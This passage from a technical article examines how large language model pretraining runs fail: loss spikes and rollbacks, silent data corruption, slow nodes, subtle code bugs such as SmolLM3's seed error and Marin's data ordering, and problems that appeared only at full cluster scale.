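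These thresholds fit one stretch of training. The team changed the data mix after phase 1. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of that phase but was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps of phase 2. Under the same thresholds, ordinary steps in phase 2 would have exceeded 0.97, so only the 1.2 condition could have identified a spike. *K2-Horizon* warns that the thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts. Another team could copy the monitor's code in minutes but would have to choose its own thresholds.

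A warning before the spike would be more useful, but the team found no clear early warning in the gradient norm. They modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step, accounting for other recent spikes and restarts. Only the gradient norm in the last ten steps was clearly associated with a spike. When it was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm between 11 and 100 steps earlier added no measurable information. The team doesn't treat the late rise as a warning because it may simply be the beginning of the spike. This result covers only the gradient norm of the whole model, and other metrics may give more notice, as the growing attention logits did in the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues.

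### Forty rollbacks

After a spike, the team usually restarted the largest model from its latest checkpoint. They went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The longest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

Each restart or rollback discards the steps that the run took after the checkpoint, and the run then has to repeat them. The team counted spikes on these discarded branches separately from spikes in the history that led to the finished model.

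| Model | Spikes in final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

In the largest model's run, 69 percent of the spikes in phase 1 and 35 percent in phase 2 occurred on branches that were discarded. The finished model's history therefore contains far fewer spikes than the full run. However, these shares partly reflect how often the team restarted, because a spike that returned on every replay was counted each time.

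The 3.7B model had 225 spikes in its final history and only one rollback, so most spikes needed no intervention. The 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches at every step, so if bad batches alone caused the spikes, the two models should have had similar numbers of spikes and rollbacks. The 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final history as the 32B model and more than three times as many rollbacks. It also used twice the learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

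The learning rate may also explain why spikes continued so late. Five of the six models held it at its peak throughout pretraining. The exception, the 0.9B model, gradually lowered its rate, and 91 percent of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of the run. The largest model then trained for another 57,000 steps on longer texts, while its learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. During those steps, its spikes were mostly marginal and its deepest rollback was 1,249 steps, but it still needed three rollbacks, about as many per step as in phase 2. The data and the length of the texts also changed, so this is only suggestive evidence for lowering the rate.

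### Stuck at one checkpoint

The largest model was most unstable near the end of phase 1. Around step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Guessing uniformly among the model's 250,624 tokens would give a loss of only 12.4, so on average the model was assigning the correct token a lower probability than uniform guessing would.

The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again, slightly earlier than before. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked, beginning anywhere from step 199,538 to 199,542. In one of them, the loss had passed 9 by step 199,540, and the run stopped three steps later. Small random differences between replays did not reliably prevent the spike.

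The engineers then rolled back 3,500 steps, to step 196,000. This time the run passed the point where it had failed without a spike, apparently on the same data. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also passed it, presumably because they used a new checkpoint that the replay had saved there. If so, the same batches destabilized one version of the model but not another that had reached the same step by a slightly different route. This matches what Google's engineers found with PaLM.

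Spikes soon returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but failed again within a few dozen steps each time. It got past this stretch after a rollback to step 200,000.

The monitor detected failures and relaunched the run, with no limit on how often it could resume from the same checkpoint. The team deliberately set no limit, reasoning that repeated failures at one step would show an engineer that the checkpoint was bad. The engineer would then decide when to stop retrying and how far back to go, and so how much training to give up.

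The team had little to guide its choice of how far to roll back. Going back 3,500 steps worked in the first case and 500 in the second, and the team doesn't know whether a shorter rollback would have worked in the first. But this decision may not need a person. A program could start by going back 250 steps, the distance between checkpoints, and double the distance after every failed replay. In the second case, its second attempt would have gone back from step 200,500 to step 200,000. It is harder to decide when to conclude that rollbacks aren't fixing the underlying problem.

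### When rollbacks are not enough

The Chinese company DeepSeek had recurring loss spikes while training its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rollbacks restored training only temporarily. The engineers noticed that the spikes always came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the router, which chooses experts for each token, seemed to make these values worse.

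They tried to break this feedback loop by making the router lag behind the rest of the network. The software fetches each batch several steps early, chooses the experts using the model's parameters at that moment, and stores the choices. When training reaches that batch, the up-to-date network processes it with the stored choices. Training this way takes about 20 percent longer, so the system uses the method only after it detects a spike. It rolls back a short way, turns the method on for a while, and then returns to normal training. The total increase in training time was negligible.

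The engineers also limited the extreme values directly. Each expert multiplies two sets of intermediate values. The engineers restricted one set to between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. They report that the two remedies kept training stable without hurting the model, but they don't know why they work. Once the engineers had found the pattern, software could handle spikes that the K2-Horizon team would have passed to an engineer. But people had to find that pattern, which meant looking at more than the loss curve and deciding that another rollback wouldn't fix the problem.

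Changes to the architecture can be hard to evaluate afterwards. In four of its models, the K2-Horizon team normalized each vector in four separate groups instead of all at once. Ordinary normalization lets a single entry in a vector of width d grow as large as √d, or about 64 for the 7B model, and grouping halves that limit. The team credits this change with substantially better stability across model sizes. The largest model didn't have the change and needed the most rollbacks per step, which is consistent with that claim, but the 7B model did have it and was the least stable of the other five.

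### Runs with almost no spikes

Some teams report hardly any trouble. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Moonshot used the Muon optimizer, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam rescales the update to each parameter separately. Models trained with Muon learned more from the same amount of text, but their attention logits grew out of control more often than with Adam. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the logits quickly passed 1,000.

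The existing remedies didn't suit Moonshot. QK-norm was incompatible with its memory-saving form of attention, which never fully reconstructs the key vectors when the finished model is in use. Soft-capping limits the logits only after the queries and keys have been multiplied, so the products themselves can keep growing. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, the software takes the largest logit S in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and computes

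γ = min(1, 100 / S)

It then multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. If the largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the same inputs would give a logit of 100. It doesn't change heads whose logits stay below 100. Moonshot's form of attention requires slightly different treatment for some of the weights. In the full run, the largest logits soon reached the limit of 100, then settled below it after about 30 percent of training.

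This is good evidence that QK-Clip controls attention logits at full scale. The evidence that it prevented spikes is weaker, because Moonshot didn't train the trillion-parameter model without it.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one isolated spike in the whole run of a mixture-of-experts model. Its engineers credit detailed monitoring of the optimizer and the individual experts with helping them find and fix recurring problems. They had to interpret the measurements and choose the fixes themselves rather than just follow a recipe.

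A smooth loss curve can also leave out problems that engineers had to fix. The curves in *Kimi K2* and *Step 3.5 Flash* omit the start of training, when both of Mellum2's bad-data spikes occurred. The curve in *K2-V2* omits the stretches that rollbacks erased. Whether a rise counts as a spike also depends on the definition. A rise of 0.06 could count under the K2-Horizon formula but would be hard to see on the *Kimi K2* graph, which covers losses from 1.3 to 2.0.

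Newer runs have not been steadily more stable. People often cite DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from 2024, as a run that needed no rollbacks, but its much larger successor had serious instability. K2-Horizon's 40 rollbacks came more than a year after Moonshot published QK-Clip. Better recipes remove known problems, and a team that closely copies a proven design may need to intervene very little. But teams keep changing their designs to get better or cheaper models, and these changes can cause new problems. Moonshot's switch to Muon, for example, created the problem that QK-Clip had to solve.

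The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) shows how much judgment can go into a run with no loss spikes. The final run had none, but the first few attempts failed. Training looked normal at first, then the router sent tokens to the experts more and more unevenly until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. The engineers tried several fixes, but each helped only for a while. Short of time, they made six changes at once, and the next run worked, but they can't tell which changes were necessary. They had also adopted z-loss for stability, but a bug set its weight to zero, so a team that copied the intended recipe would add a safeguard that was inactive in the successful run.

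## Which faults damage a run without stopping it?

Some faults damage a run while the GPUs keep computing and the loss keeps falling. The hardware returns wrong numbers, the job runs slower than it should, or a bug makes the model worse. Restarts and rollbacks begin when a person or a program notices a problem, but these faults don't end the job, as a crashed GPU does, or set off a monitor, as a large loss spike does.

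The harm from such a fault depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Llama 3's training lost at most 17 minutes per interruption on average. A fault that makes every step take 10 percent longer wastes that much time in about three hours, and it can continue for weeks. Wrong numbers can also be saved in checkpoints, so restarting from those checkpoints brings the damage back.

### How one wrong number spreads

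Silent data corruption usually comes from a chip defect that appears only under heavy load, at certain temperatures or after long use. Suppose a defective GPU computes one gradient entry as 1,000 instead of 0.001. In Llama 3's main layout, 128 copies of the model averaged their gradients, so the average for that entry would be about 7.8. Every copy would receive that average and make the same wrong update. The copies would stay identical, so comparing their weights would not reveal the error.

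The error also raises the gradient norm to about 7.8, so clipping at 1.0 shrinks every gradient almost eightfold on that step, including the billions of correct ones. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam moves the affected parameter by a total of about six times the learning rate as its two moving averages decay. The parameter then hardly moves for several hundred steps, because v, the average of squared gradients, is still far too large.

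One misplaced parameter rarely matters. An error in the forward pass can do more harm, because later layers use the wrong value as input and it can distort gradients throughout the network. A wrong but plausible number is harder to catch than a NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as zero divided by zero), which engineers soon notice because everything calculated from it becomes NaN too.

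*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent corruption in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults spread NaNs, some caused short spikes in the loss, the gradient norm or the attention logits, and some made the parameters diverge lastingly from those of a fault-free run. A spike caused by a bad chip can therefore look like one caused by the optimizer, and an engineer who responds by lowering the learning rate leaves the bad chip in place.

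Teams can count only the silent data corruption they detect. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta detected one every nine days while training Llama 3, and roughly one every two days on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs, estimated from that job's overall failure rate. The later rate is more than twice as high per GPU, but better detection may explain some of the increase.

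### What faulty nodes did to training

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, which removed the usual rounding differences. All the healthy nodes therefore produced identical results, and any difference within a pair came from the fault.

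In the forward pass of the attention layers, one node computed nearly 3 percent of values incorrectly, another computed about four in a billion incorrectly, and several made no errors. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large. The gradients still stayed close to correct, with the error on the worst node reaching 5.1 percent of the length of the true gradient.

Errors also came in bursts. One node trained perfectly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift from its healthy partner's. In pretraining, the faulty nodes' weights drifted, but their loss curves looked identical to the healthy node's. Most nodes drifted at about the same speed, however often they made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only nudged training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drove the paths apart.

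Training that follows a different path doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Their answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on a reading-comprehension task, one node's loss spiked near the end of training and its model scored zero, compared with 91 percent for the healthy node's. The same node gave normal results on the two other tasks reported alongside it. Loss spiked earlier in training on two other nodes, and those models recovered.

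The implications for a frontier run are unclear. Each model in the study trained entirely on one faulty node, while in a large run healthy nodes would dilute the errors. But a large run also gives a fault far more time to do damage. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in pretraining and suggest their runs may have been too short or their models too small.

### Replaying a step on other hardware

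The experiment also shows that engineers can expose a fault by repeating a calculation on another machine and comparing the results. Ma and colleagues propose doing this during training with a "shadow" copy of the model. On each step, the shadow repeats the work of one regular copy on the same inputs and compares the gradients before they are averaged. They first tried adding checksums to each matrix multiplication, which needs less computation, but this didn't detect the errors reliably.

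For a run with 128 copies, a shadow would add less than 1 percent to the number of GPUs. At Llama 3's six seconds per step, it would check each copy about every 13 minutes. That is often enough to catch a constant fault quickly, but not an intermittent one. If a copy went wrong at random on one step in a thousand, the shadow would take nearly nine days on average to catch it. A mismatch also would not show whether the copy or the shadow was at fault.

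Wang resolves that ambiguity with a majority vote, as SCOUT does to locate hangs. Several GPUs replay the same layer with the same input and random numbers, and each reduces its result to a short numerical signature for comparison. To save time, the system replays only a sample of layers and rotates through them.

The replay runs alongside the live job because a test on an idle machine may not trigger the fault. Ma and colleagues found that one node hardly ever produced errors when they stopped to compare results after every part of a layer, but produced them on every step when they compared only once per step, which kept the chips busier.

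Replays also help engineers choose which checkpoint to restore. A checkpoint file can be intact and still contain corrupted weights, so Wang's system restores a recent in-memory checkpoint only if clean replays cover it. Otherwise, it goes back to the latest verified checkpoint.

Altenbernd and Wiesner suggest looking for suspicious parameter updates and recomputing only those steps. This limited the harm in their tests and avoids having to compute every step twice. This method would probably miss a fault like the one on Ma and colleagues' tenth node, which persistently disturbed the gradients without affecting the loss, but a fault that mild may not need to be caught.

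### Why two studies of slow jobs disagree

Faults can also slow a run without stopping it. *From Detection to Recovery*, a May 2026 report by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes a 504-GPU cluster whose operators repeatedly excluded two nodes that still worked but had become slow. The cluster had no tool for timing individual steps, so the operators found slow nodes only by noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others.

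Lablup cites two studies, from very different settings, to show that stragglers are widespread. In one, 59 percent of large jobs had stragglers, with an average delay of 34.59 percent. In the other, stragglers affected 42.5 percent of jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of GPU-hours.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Shared with other kinds of work | Dedicated to training (ByteDance) |
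| Jobs examined | 27 | 3,079 |
| GPUs per job | 512 to 1,024 | 128 or more |
| Period | July 2024 | January to May 2024 |
| Main causes | Network congestion | Uneven work, software pauses |

The first pair of figures comes from *GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. The 59 percent is 16 of 27 jobs, a detail that Lablup leaves out. Even if the 27 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 40 to 75 percent.

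Network congestion slowed all 16 jobs, and three of them also had other problems, such as slow GPUs. In one 1,024-GPU job, congestion cut the speed by 80 percent about an hour in. Then a GPU overheated, and the job fell to a tenth of its normal speed. Among small test jobs, only 6 of 392 on a single node slowed down, compared with 43 of 107 spread over four nodes. Congestion caused 42 of those 43 slowdowns.

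The second pair comes from Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*. They recorded how long each operation took on each GPU, then simulated the job again as if equivalent operations had all taken the same time. If the real job took T and the simulated one T_ideal, then

slowdown S = T / T_ideal

share of GPU-hours wasted = 1 − 1/S

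A job counted as affected if S was above 1.1, meaning at least 9 percent of its GPU-hours were wasted. By the same formula, the 34.59 percent delay in the first study corresponds to about 26 percent waste, well above ByteDance's 10.4 percent.

Defective machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7 percent of ByteDance's slow jobs, although those jobs took three times as long as they should have. The more common causes left every component working as designed:

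- **The last pipeline stage had too much to do.** It has to compute the output logits and the loss as well as its share of the layers. In one test, the logits took over nine times as long as a normal layer. Engineers can give the last stage fewer layers, but they can only move whole layers, so some imbalance remains.
- **Some batches took longer than others.** The time for attention grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much of that work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Sharing the long texts out more evenly made one job 23.9 percent faster.
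- **Python paused to free memory.** Each pause lasts a few tenths of a second, but the processes pause at different times and each one holds up the whole job. Making all of them pause together, every 500 steps, sped up one job by 12.6 percent.

The studies disagree partly because their clusters and methods differed. ByteDance's network had capacity to spare and carried only training jobs, so there was little congestion. Wu and colleagues searched for moments when a job became slower, which would miss a job that is slow throughout because its pipeline is badly divided. Lin and colleagues found that most slow jobs were slow throughout. They also discarded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times, which may have removed some of the worst hardware.

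Strictly speaking, then, most of ByteDance's stragglers weren't fail-slow faults, and replacing nodes wouldn't have helped. Settings can also slow training on other clusters. *Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting stragglers, reports that correcting a CPU setting increased training speed by up to 15 percent on the same GPUs.

When one GPU slows down, the others wait for it and all of them look underused, so utilization alone is not enough to find the cause. Wu and colleagues' software first detects a lasting increase in step time, then compares groups of GPUs that exchange equal amounts of data, and briefly pauses training to test the slowest groups. It diagnosed 498 of 499 test jobs correctly.

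ByteDance's tool displays each GPU's delay on a grid, arranged by model copy and pipeline stage. On-call engineers compare the grid with known patterns. In its first month, the tool helped them find three cases of faulty machines and two of uneven workloads. ByteDance's larger jobs were no slower than its smaller ones, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is partly because engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more closely.

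### SmolLM3's trillion-token restart

Bugs in the training code can be just as hard to notice, and they affect every GPU. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens. The team had to restart after the first trillion because of a "subtle tensor parallelism bug".

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU fills its own slice of every weight matrix with random numbers before training. The generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), all the GPUs sharing a layer used the same seed, so their slices could begin as copies of one another. Adding each GPU's position in the group to the seed fixed this.

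Duplicate units are a problem because training may not separate them. Two units in a layer with the same incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so they keep getting the same updates. If a layer of 8,000 units were split across two GPUs and both halves were identical, it would be only as expressive as a layer of 4,000. The model would still learn, but its loss would not fall as far.

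The model performed worse than expected after a trillion tokens, 9 percent of the run's planned total. The developers caught the problem only because they were comparing the model's progress closely, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook. At the speed that Meta reached per GPU, training on those tokens would have taken about 12,500 GPU-hours. None of that training could be salvaged, because the fault was in the model's initial weights.

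### Marin's data order

The fault in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run concerned the order of the training data. A run should draw its text in random order, but storing a shuffled list of billions of items is awkward. Marin instead calculated the order with a linear congruential formula, which turns the step i into a position in the dataset:

position = (a × i + c) mod N

Here N is the number of items, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If a and N share no common factor, every item comes up exactly once, but each position is the same distance from the last, mod N. With N = 1,000, a = 501 and c = 0, the order begins 0, 501, 2, 503, 4, 505. The run would move through two parts of the dataset in nearly their stored order, so if the text varied across the dataset, the training mix would change during the run. A better multiplier would make the pattern less obvious but wouldn't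 remove it.

The developers found the fault during the cooldown, the last stage of the run, when they lowered the learning rate and switched to higher-quality data. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the clue was a "phase shift" in the training loss. The developers also found that a cached dataset contained material from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, which could have made the model look better at maths than it was.

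They replaced the formula with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of i into two halves, L and R, and repeats one operation several times:

(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ F(R))

F scrambles its input, and ⊕ flips the digits of L wherever F(R) has a 1. Anyone who knows R can compute F(R) and recover L, so no two steps lead to the same item. Neighbouring steps still land far apart.

The developers also cleaned the data, then reran the cooldown, and this time the loss was smooth. Marin reports much better coding and maths scores, including on GSM8K, than after the first cooldown. Because the data and the shuffle both changed, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new order. Rerunning one stage took much less compute than SmolLM3's full restart, but it would not have undone any harm the old order did earlier in the run.

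### Would a checklist have caught them?

An engineer with a checklist could now catch both bugs in minutes. For SmolLM3, they would compare the initial weights on different GPUs. For Marin, they would check that each stretch of training contains the intended mix of sources.

The more obvious tests could have missed these faults. Comparing the parallel code's output with a single GPU's can't reveal a bad seed if both load the same weights, because the calculation itself is correct. To find the fault, engineers would have to train a small model from random weights with and without tensor parallelism, long enough for a gap to appear. Marin's formula would also have passed a test checking that every item appears exactly once.

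Hardware checks have to continue after launch. In Ma and colleagues' study, some nodes began to fail only after they had been used for training. Even a well-known fix may not be widely used. ByteDance, for example, leaves synchronized memory clearing off by default because the right interval differs from job to job. If the interval is too long, the job runs out of memory and crashes.

The best defence against a fault that nobody has thought to list is an expectation of how the run should look. The SmolLM3 team had an expectation of the model's progress, so they could tell that it was doing badly even though its loss was falling. A more informal comparison exposed another fault when they later trained SmolLM3 to hold conversations. The benchmark scores looked acceptable, but the model didn't talk like a pirate when told to. The team found that their code had deleted every such instruction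 from the training data.

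## What do teams discover only at full scale?

Few teams can afford a full-scale test run, so their expectations of a large run come mostly from smaller ones. They test settings on small models, use simple formulas to adapt the best ones to the full-size model, and add nodes to the job in stages. These tests work well for many questions about the model, but they are worse at revealing problems that depend on the number of machines or occur too rarely to appear in a short run.

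### How the K2-Horizon team chose its settings

Comparing nine learning rates on a 375-billion-parameter model would take nine full-scale training runs. In *K2-Horizon*, the team instead swept the rates on small dense models, giving each the same number of training tokens per parameter, and extrapolated using its rule that the best rate falls as the inverse square root of the parameter count.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the team counted only the parameters that each token uses. Excluding the embeddings and output layer, the smallest model in the family has 0.88 billion parameters, and it trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0008. The largest uses 23.6 billion per token, about 27 times as many. The rule therefore gives 0.0008 / √27, or about 0.00015, and the team chose 0.00014.

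Counting all 376 billion parameters would have given about 0.00004, a quarter of that rate. The team tested whether the idle experts matter by training six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two of which processed each token. The best rates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.01 and showed no trend as the number of experts grew. If the total number of parameters determined the best rate, the rate should have fallen about fivefold over that range, so the larger correction is unlikely. A smaller one could easily have gone undetected because the batch size and length of training also varied between runs, and the team described the results as noisy.

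The evidence on batch size was even noisier. The team first planned batches of 67 million tokens, close to the 63 million DeepSeek had used for a run of similar length. To test this with less compute, it trained narrow dense models and shrank the batch in proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens. It then tried half that batch size, choosing the best of nine learning rates for each size.

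| Model width | Scaled-down batch (tokens) | Training loss after halving | Validation loss after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.4 million | 2.7% lower | 1.1% lower |
| 640 | 1.7 million | 5.1% lower | 0.1% higher |
| 768 | 2.1 million | 3.4% lower | 0.4% lower |

Validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, is usually a better guide to quality than training loss. It got slightly worse at one width, the one where training loss improved most. The team still halved its target, to 34 million tokens. Its widest test model had no experts and, by the square-root rule, trained on about 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of what the real model would train on. These tests don't establish that the decision was right, though it may well have been.

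The tuning made learning speed predictable in the larger runs. The team trained four models with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, scaling their settings together. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided. Yet the runs needed anywhere from 1 to 43 rollbacks, so the scaling rules predicted learning speed much better than stability.

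### From a prototype to 60 nodes

Two published accounts of the same run show more of what small tests miss. In 2025, the South Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes the work, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* covers the cluster. Upstage had 480 of NVIDIA's new B200 GPUs, in 60 nodes, and three months to train on about 20 trillion tokens.

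Upstage first built a 10-billion-parameter prototype, in which a common method for spreading tokens evenly among experts left the early layers badly unbalanced. A similar fault ended Arcee's first attempts at Trinity. Upstage fixed the problem before the full run by adding a second balancing method.

The prototype couldn't show how the network would perform with 60 nodes. Each GPU processed 5,500 tokens per second with 16 nodes but only 4,267 with 60. Upstage was using a form of data parallelism in which every GPU stores a small slice of the model and gets the rest from the others as needed, and exchanging data among all 480 GPUs had become too slow. The engineers divided the cluster into six groups of ten nodes, with a complete copy of the model in each group, so that most traffic stayed within a group. This brought throughput back up to 5,400 tokens per second per GPU.

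This was one of several fixes that together raised training speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second per GPU. Training on 19.7 trillion tokens without interruption would have taken 119 days at the lower speed and 66 at the higher speed, so the fixes let the team meet a deadline it would otherwise have missed.

Two of these problems didn't need 60 nodes to appear, and an engineer could probably have found both by measuring where the time went on a single node. In the first, the router switched to FP32 for one precision-sensitive calculation and never switched back, so the matrix multiplications that followed also ran in the slower format. Correcting this made training 13.7 percent faster. In the second, the software added padding for expert parallelism, which Upstage wasn't using. Skipping the padding gave another 14.5 percent speedup.

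Other delays came from using the B200 so soon after its release. Triton, a tool for writing GPU programs, didn't yet support the latest version of NVIDIA's programming platform, so the engineers patched it by hand. The gradient norm also became unstable when the software processed too many tokens in one combined multiplication, and limiting the number of tokens fixed this. PyTorch's developers have since fixed both problems, so a team starting on B200s today would probably never learn of them.

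### Why the run took eight hours to start

In tests on two to four nodes, loading the training data caused no trouble. On 60 nodes, preparations that should have taken minutes took more than eight hours. Each such start tied up 3,840 GPU-hours before the first training step.

Each of Upstage's worker processes loaded the whole dataset and then picked out its own share. The storage system received many small, scattered reads rather than the long, continuous ones the engineers had expected. These reads overwhelmed the service that tracks file locations, and the workers also had to wait for one another's locks.

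A shared service can look healthy until demand exceeds its capacity. If four nodes use a tenth of that capacity, sixty nodes need one and a half times as much as the service has, and requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Even careful timing in the four-node test would show almost no delay.

Finding the cause took five organizations: Upstage, NVIDIA, the cloud operator SK Telecom, the scheduling software supplier Lablup, and the storage company VAST Data. Upstage's logs showed only that training was starting late. Each node was receiving 4 to 10 gigabytes per second from storage, which looked normal. The engineers saw the pattern when they put everyone's measurements on the same timeline. Upstage then changed its code so that each worker opened only its own files, and the storage system also needed some adjustments. Start-up time fell to about eight minutes.

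Lablup, which makes part of the shared monitoring system, concludes that no single team could have isolated the problem. That may be true of the teams involved, but the main fix was a change to Upstage's own code, and an engineer who had seen the mistake before might have recognized it by reading that code. Upstage could also have timed the start at 8, 16 and 32 nodes. The shared timeline was valuable because nobody knew at first whose part of the system to examine.

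### Launches that never reached training

Even a 60-node job with working software was hard to launch. Over 73 days, operators started 104 sessions by hand, and only 13 (12.5 percent) reached training. Lablup's software could also retry a failed job automatically, about every 11 minutes. Four of the 12 chains of automatic retries (33.3 percent) got training running again.

Lablup presents this as a success rate 2.7 times as high as manual recovery, but it counts a whole chain, which averaged about six attempts, as one trial while counting each manual launch separately. The 12 chains included 61 retries, of which only about 7 percent succeeded, a lower rate than for manual launches. If six manual launches each had an independent 12.5 percent chance, at least one would succeed 55 percent of the time. With only 12 chains in the sample, a chain's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere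 from 10 to 65 percent.

Automatic retries can still be worthwhile because they run at night and on weekends. The median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where they worked and 3.3 hours in 17 manual recoveries, the longest of which took 53 hours. But three of those four cases needed only one retry, and one chain of retries failed 30 times in a row. If the first retry fails, restarting probably won't fix the fault.

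Some obstacles were administrative. After technicians replaced faulty hardware, nobody renewed the software licences for the new GPUs, so the nodes couldn't rejoin the cluster. The job needed 60 nodes, and the software kept retrying for hours because too few were available. Lablup later switched to licences that can move between machines.

The cluster's three spare nodes didn't help as much as they should have. Operators kept nodes they suspected of being slow out of the training job by running small jobs on them. This is largely why three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Every 60-node job has to leave out three nodes, so the figure mostly reflects which nodes the operators distrusted rather than how often nodes failed. Small tests are also likely to miss a few slow nodes. If three nodes in 63 are slow, a test on four randomly chosen nodes will miss all three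 82 percent of the time.

Upstage could have lost less time by using the Young–Daly formula to decide how often to save checkpoints. For most of the run, it saved one every 2.2 hours. Lablup estimates that a save took 18 seconds and that training ended abnormally every 56 hours on average. With those figures, the formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes. Saving that often would have reduced the time lost to saves and repeated work from 2.2 to about 1.3 percent, or by about 11 hours over the period Lablup studied. That saving is small compared with the time lost to the eight-hour starts, so the engineers were right to worry about those first.

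### Other teams on unfamiliar clusters

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center began training its Salamandra models on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer before the machine entered regular service. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), this made faulty GPUs more likely, and maintenance and performance tests interrupted training. Once the machine opened to other users, every new job had to wait in a queue. The engineers resubmitted jobs by hand after each error, although the scheduler let them queue follow-on jobs in advance.

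MareNostrum 5 has four GPUs per node instead of the usual eight, and each GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Layouts that worked elsewhere were therefore unreliable, so the team used short runs to search for its own. In those runs, the team also found that reading data from disk was a bottleneck, so it copied the data into each node's memory. Small tests sometimes reveal storage problems, although Upstage found a related one only after scaling up.

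Training settings that worked for smaller models did not always work at full scale. The 2- and 7-billion-parameter models trained with a gradient clipping threshold of 1.0, but the 40-billion-parameter model needed 0.3 for its first 20,000 steps to stay stable, even though its peak learning rate was already less than half of what the inverse-square-root rule would give, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model. The OPT team had also arrived at a threshold of 0.3 by trial and error.

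The Barcelona team reports that hardware failures lengthened training only slightly. Access to the machine mattered more for the largest model, which had to switch between 2,048 and 512 GPUs as other users' demand changed. The team expected that model's training to take about 215 days.

The LLM360 group trained its 65-billion-parameter model on a cluster that NVIDIA hosted and maintained, and *LLM360 K2* reports hardware trouble almost every week. That frequency was predictable, since at Llama 3's failure rate a job on 480 GPUs would stop about every four and a half days. Six of the 11 types of failure that the group lists involve storage or cloud services, including full disks, file systems that wouldn't attach, and network outages, so preparing only for broken GPUs would have covered less than half of the list.

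The group does not report the total time it lost, but its checkpoints allow a rough estimate of how much each failure lost. It saved 360 checkpoints during the main stage of training. If it trained at the best speed the OPT team reached on the same type of GPU, it saved one about every six hours, so an average failure would destroy about three hours of work.

Imbue, an AI company, trained a 70-billion-parameter model in a few months with a small team. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* calls setting up the cluster "an enormous challenge", even with help from Dell, NVIDIA and the cloud provider Voltage Park. The guide starts with installing the operating system, which a team renting a finished cluster may never have to do. Imbue also released many of its scripts for checking machine health, and describes such scripts as critical and often undisclosed.

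### What surprised OpenAI

The teams in these accounts were new to their cluster or to the scale of the run. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it began GPT-4.5, and its engineers had done several very large test runs to reduce the risk. In April 2025, team members discussed the training in a recorded conversation, which Glenn Lockwood quotes at length and comments on in *GPT-4.5*.

OpenAI couldn't get enough computing power in one cluster, so it trained GPT-4.5 across several, which meant changing software that had worked for GPT-4. The run began well below the expected speed, and early estimates from the status tracker put training time at about two years. The estimate became manageable after the engineers fixed several problems during the run. Amin Tootoonchian, one of the engineers, said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the team could keep up with on its earlier software.

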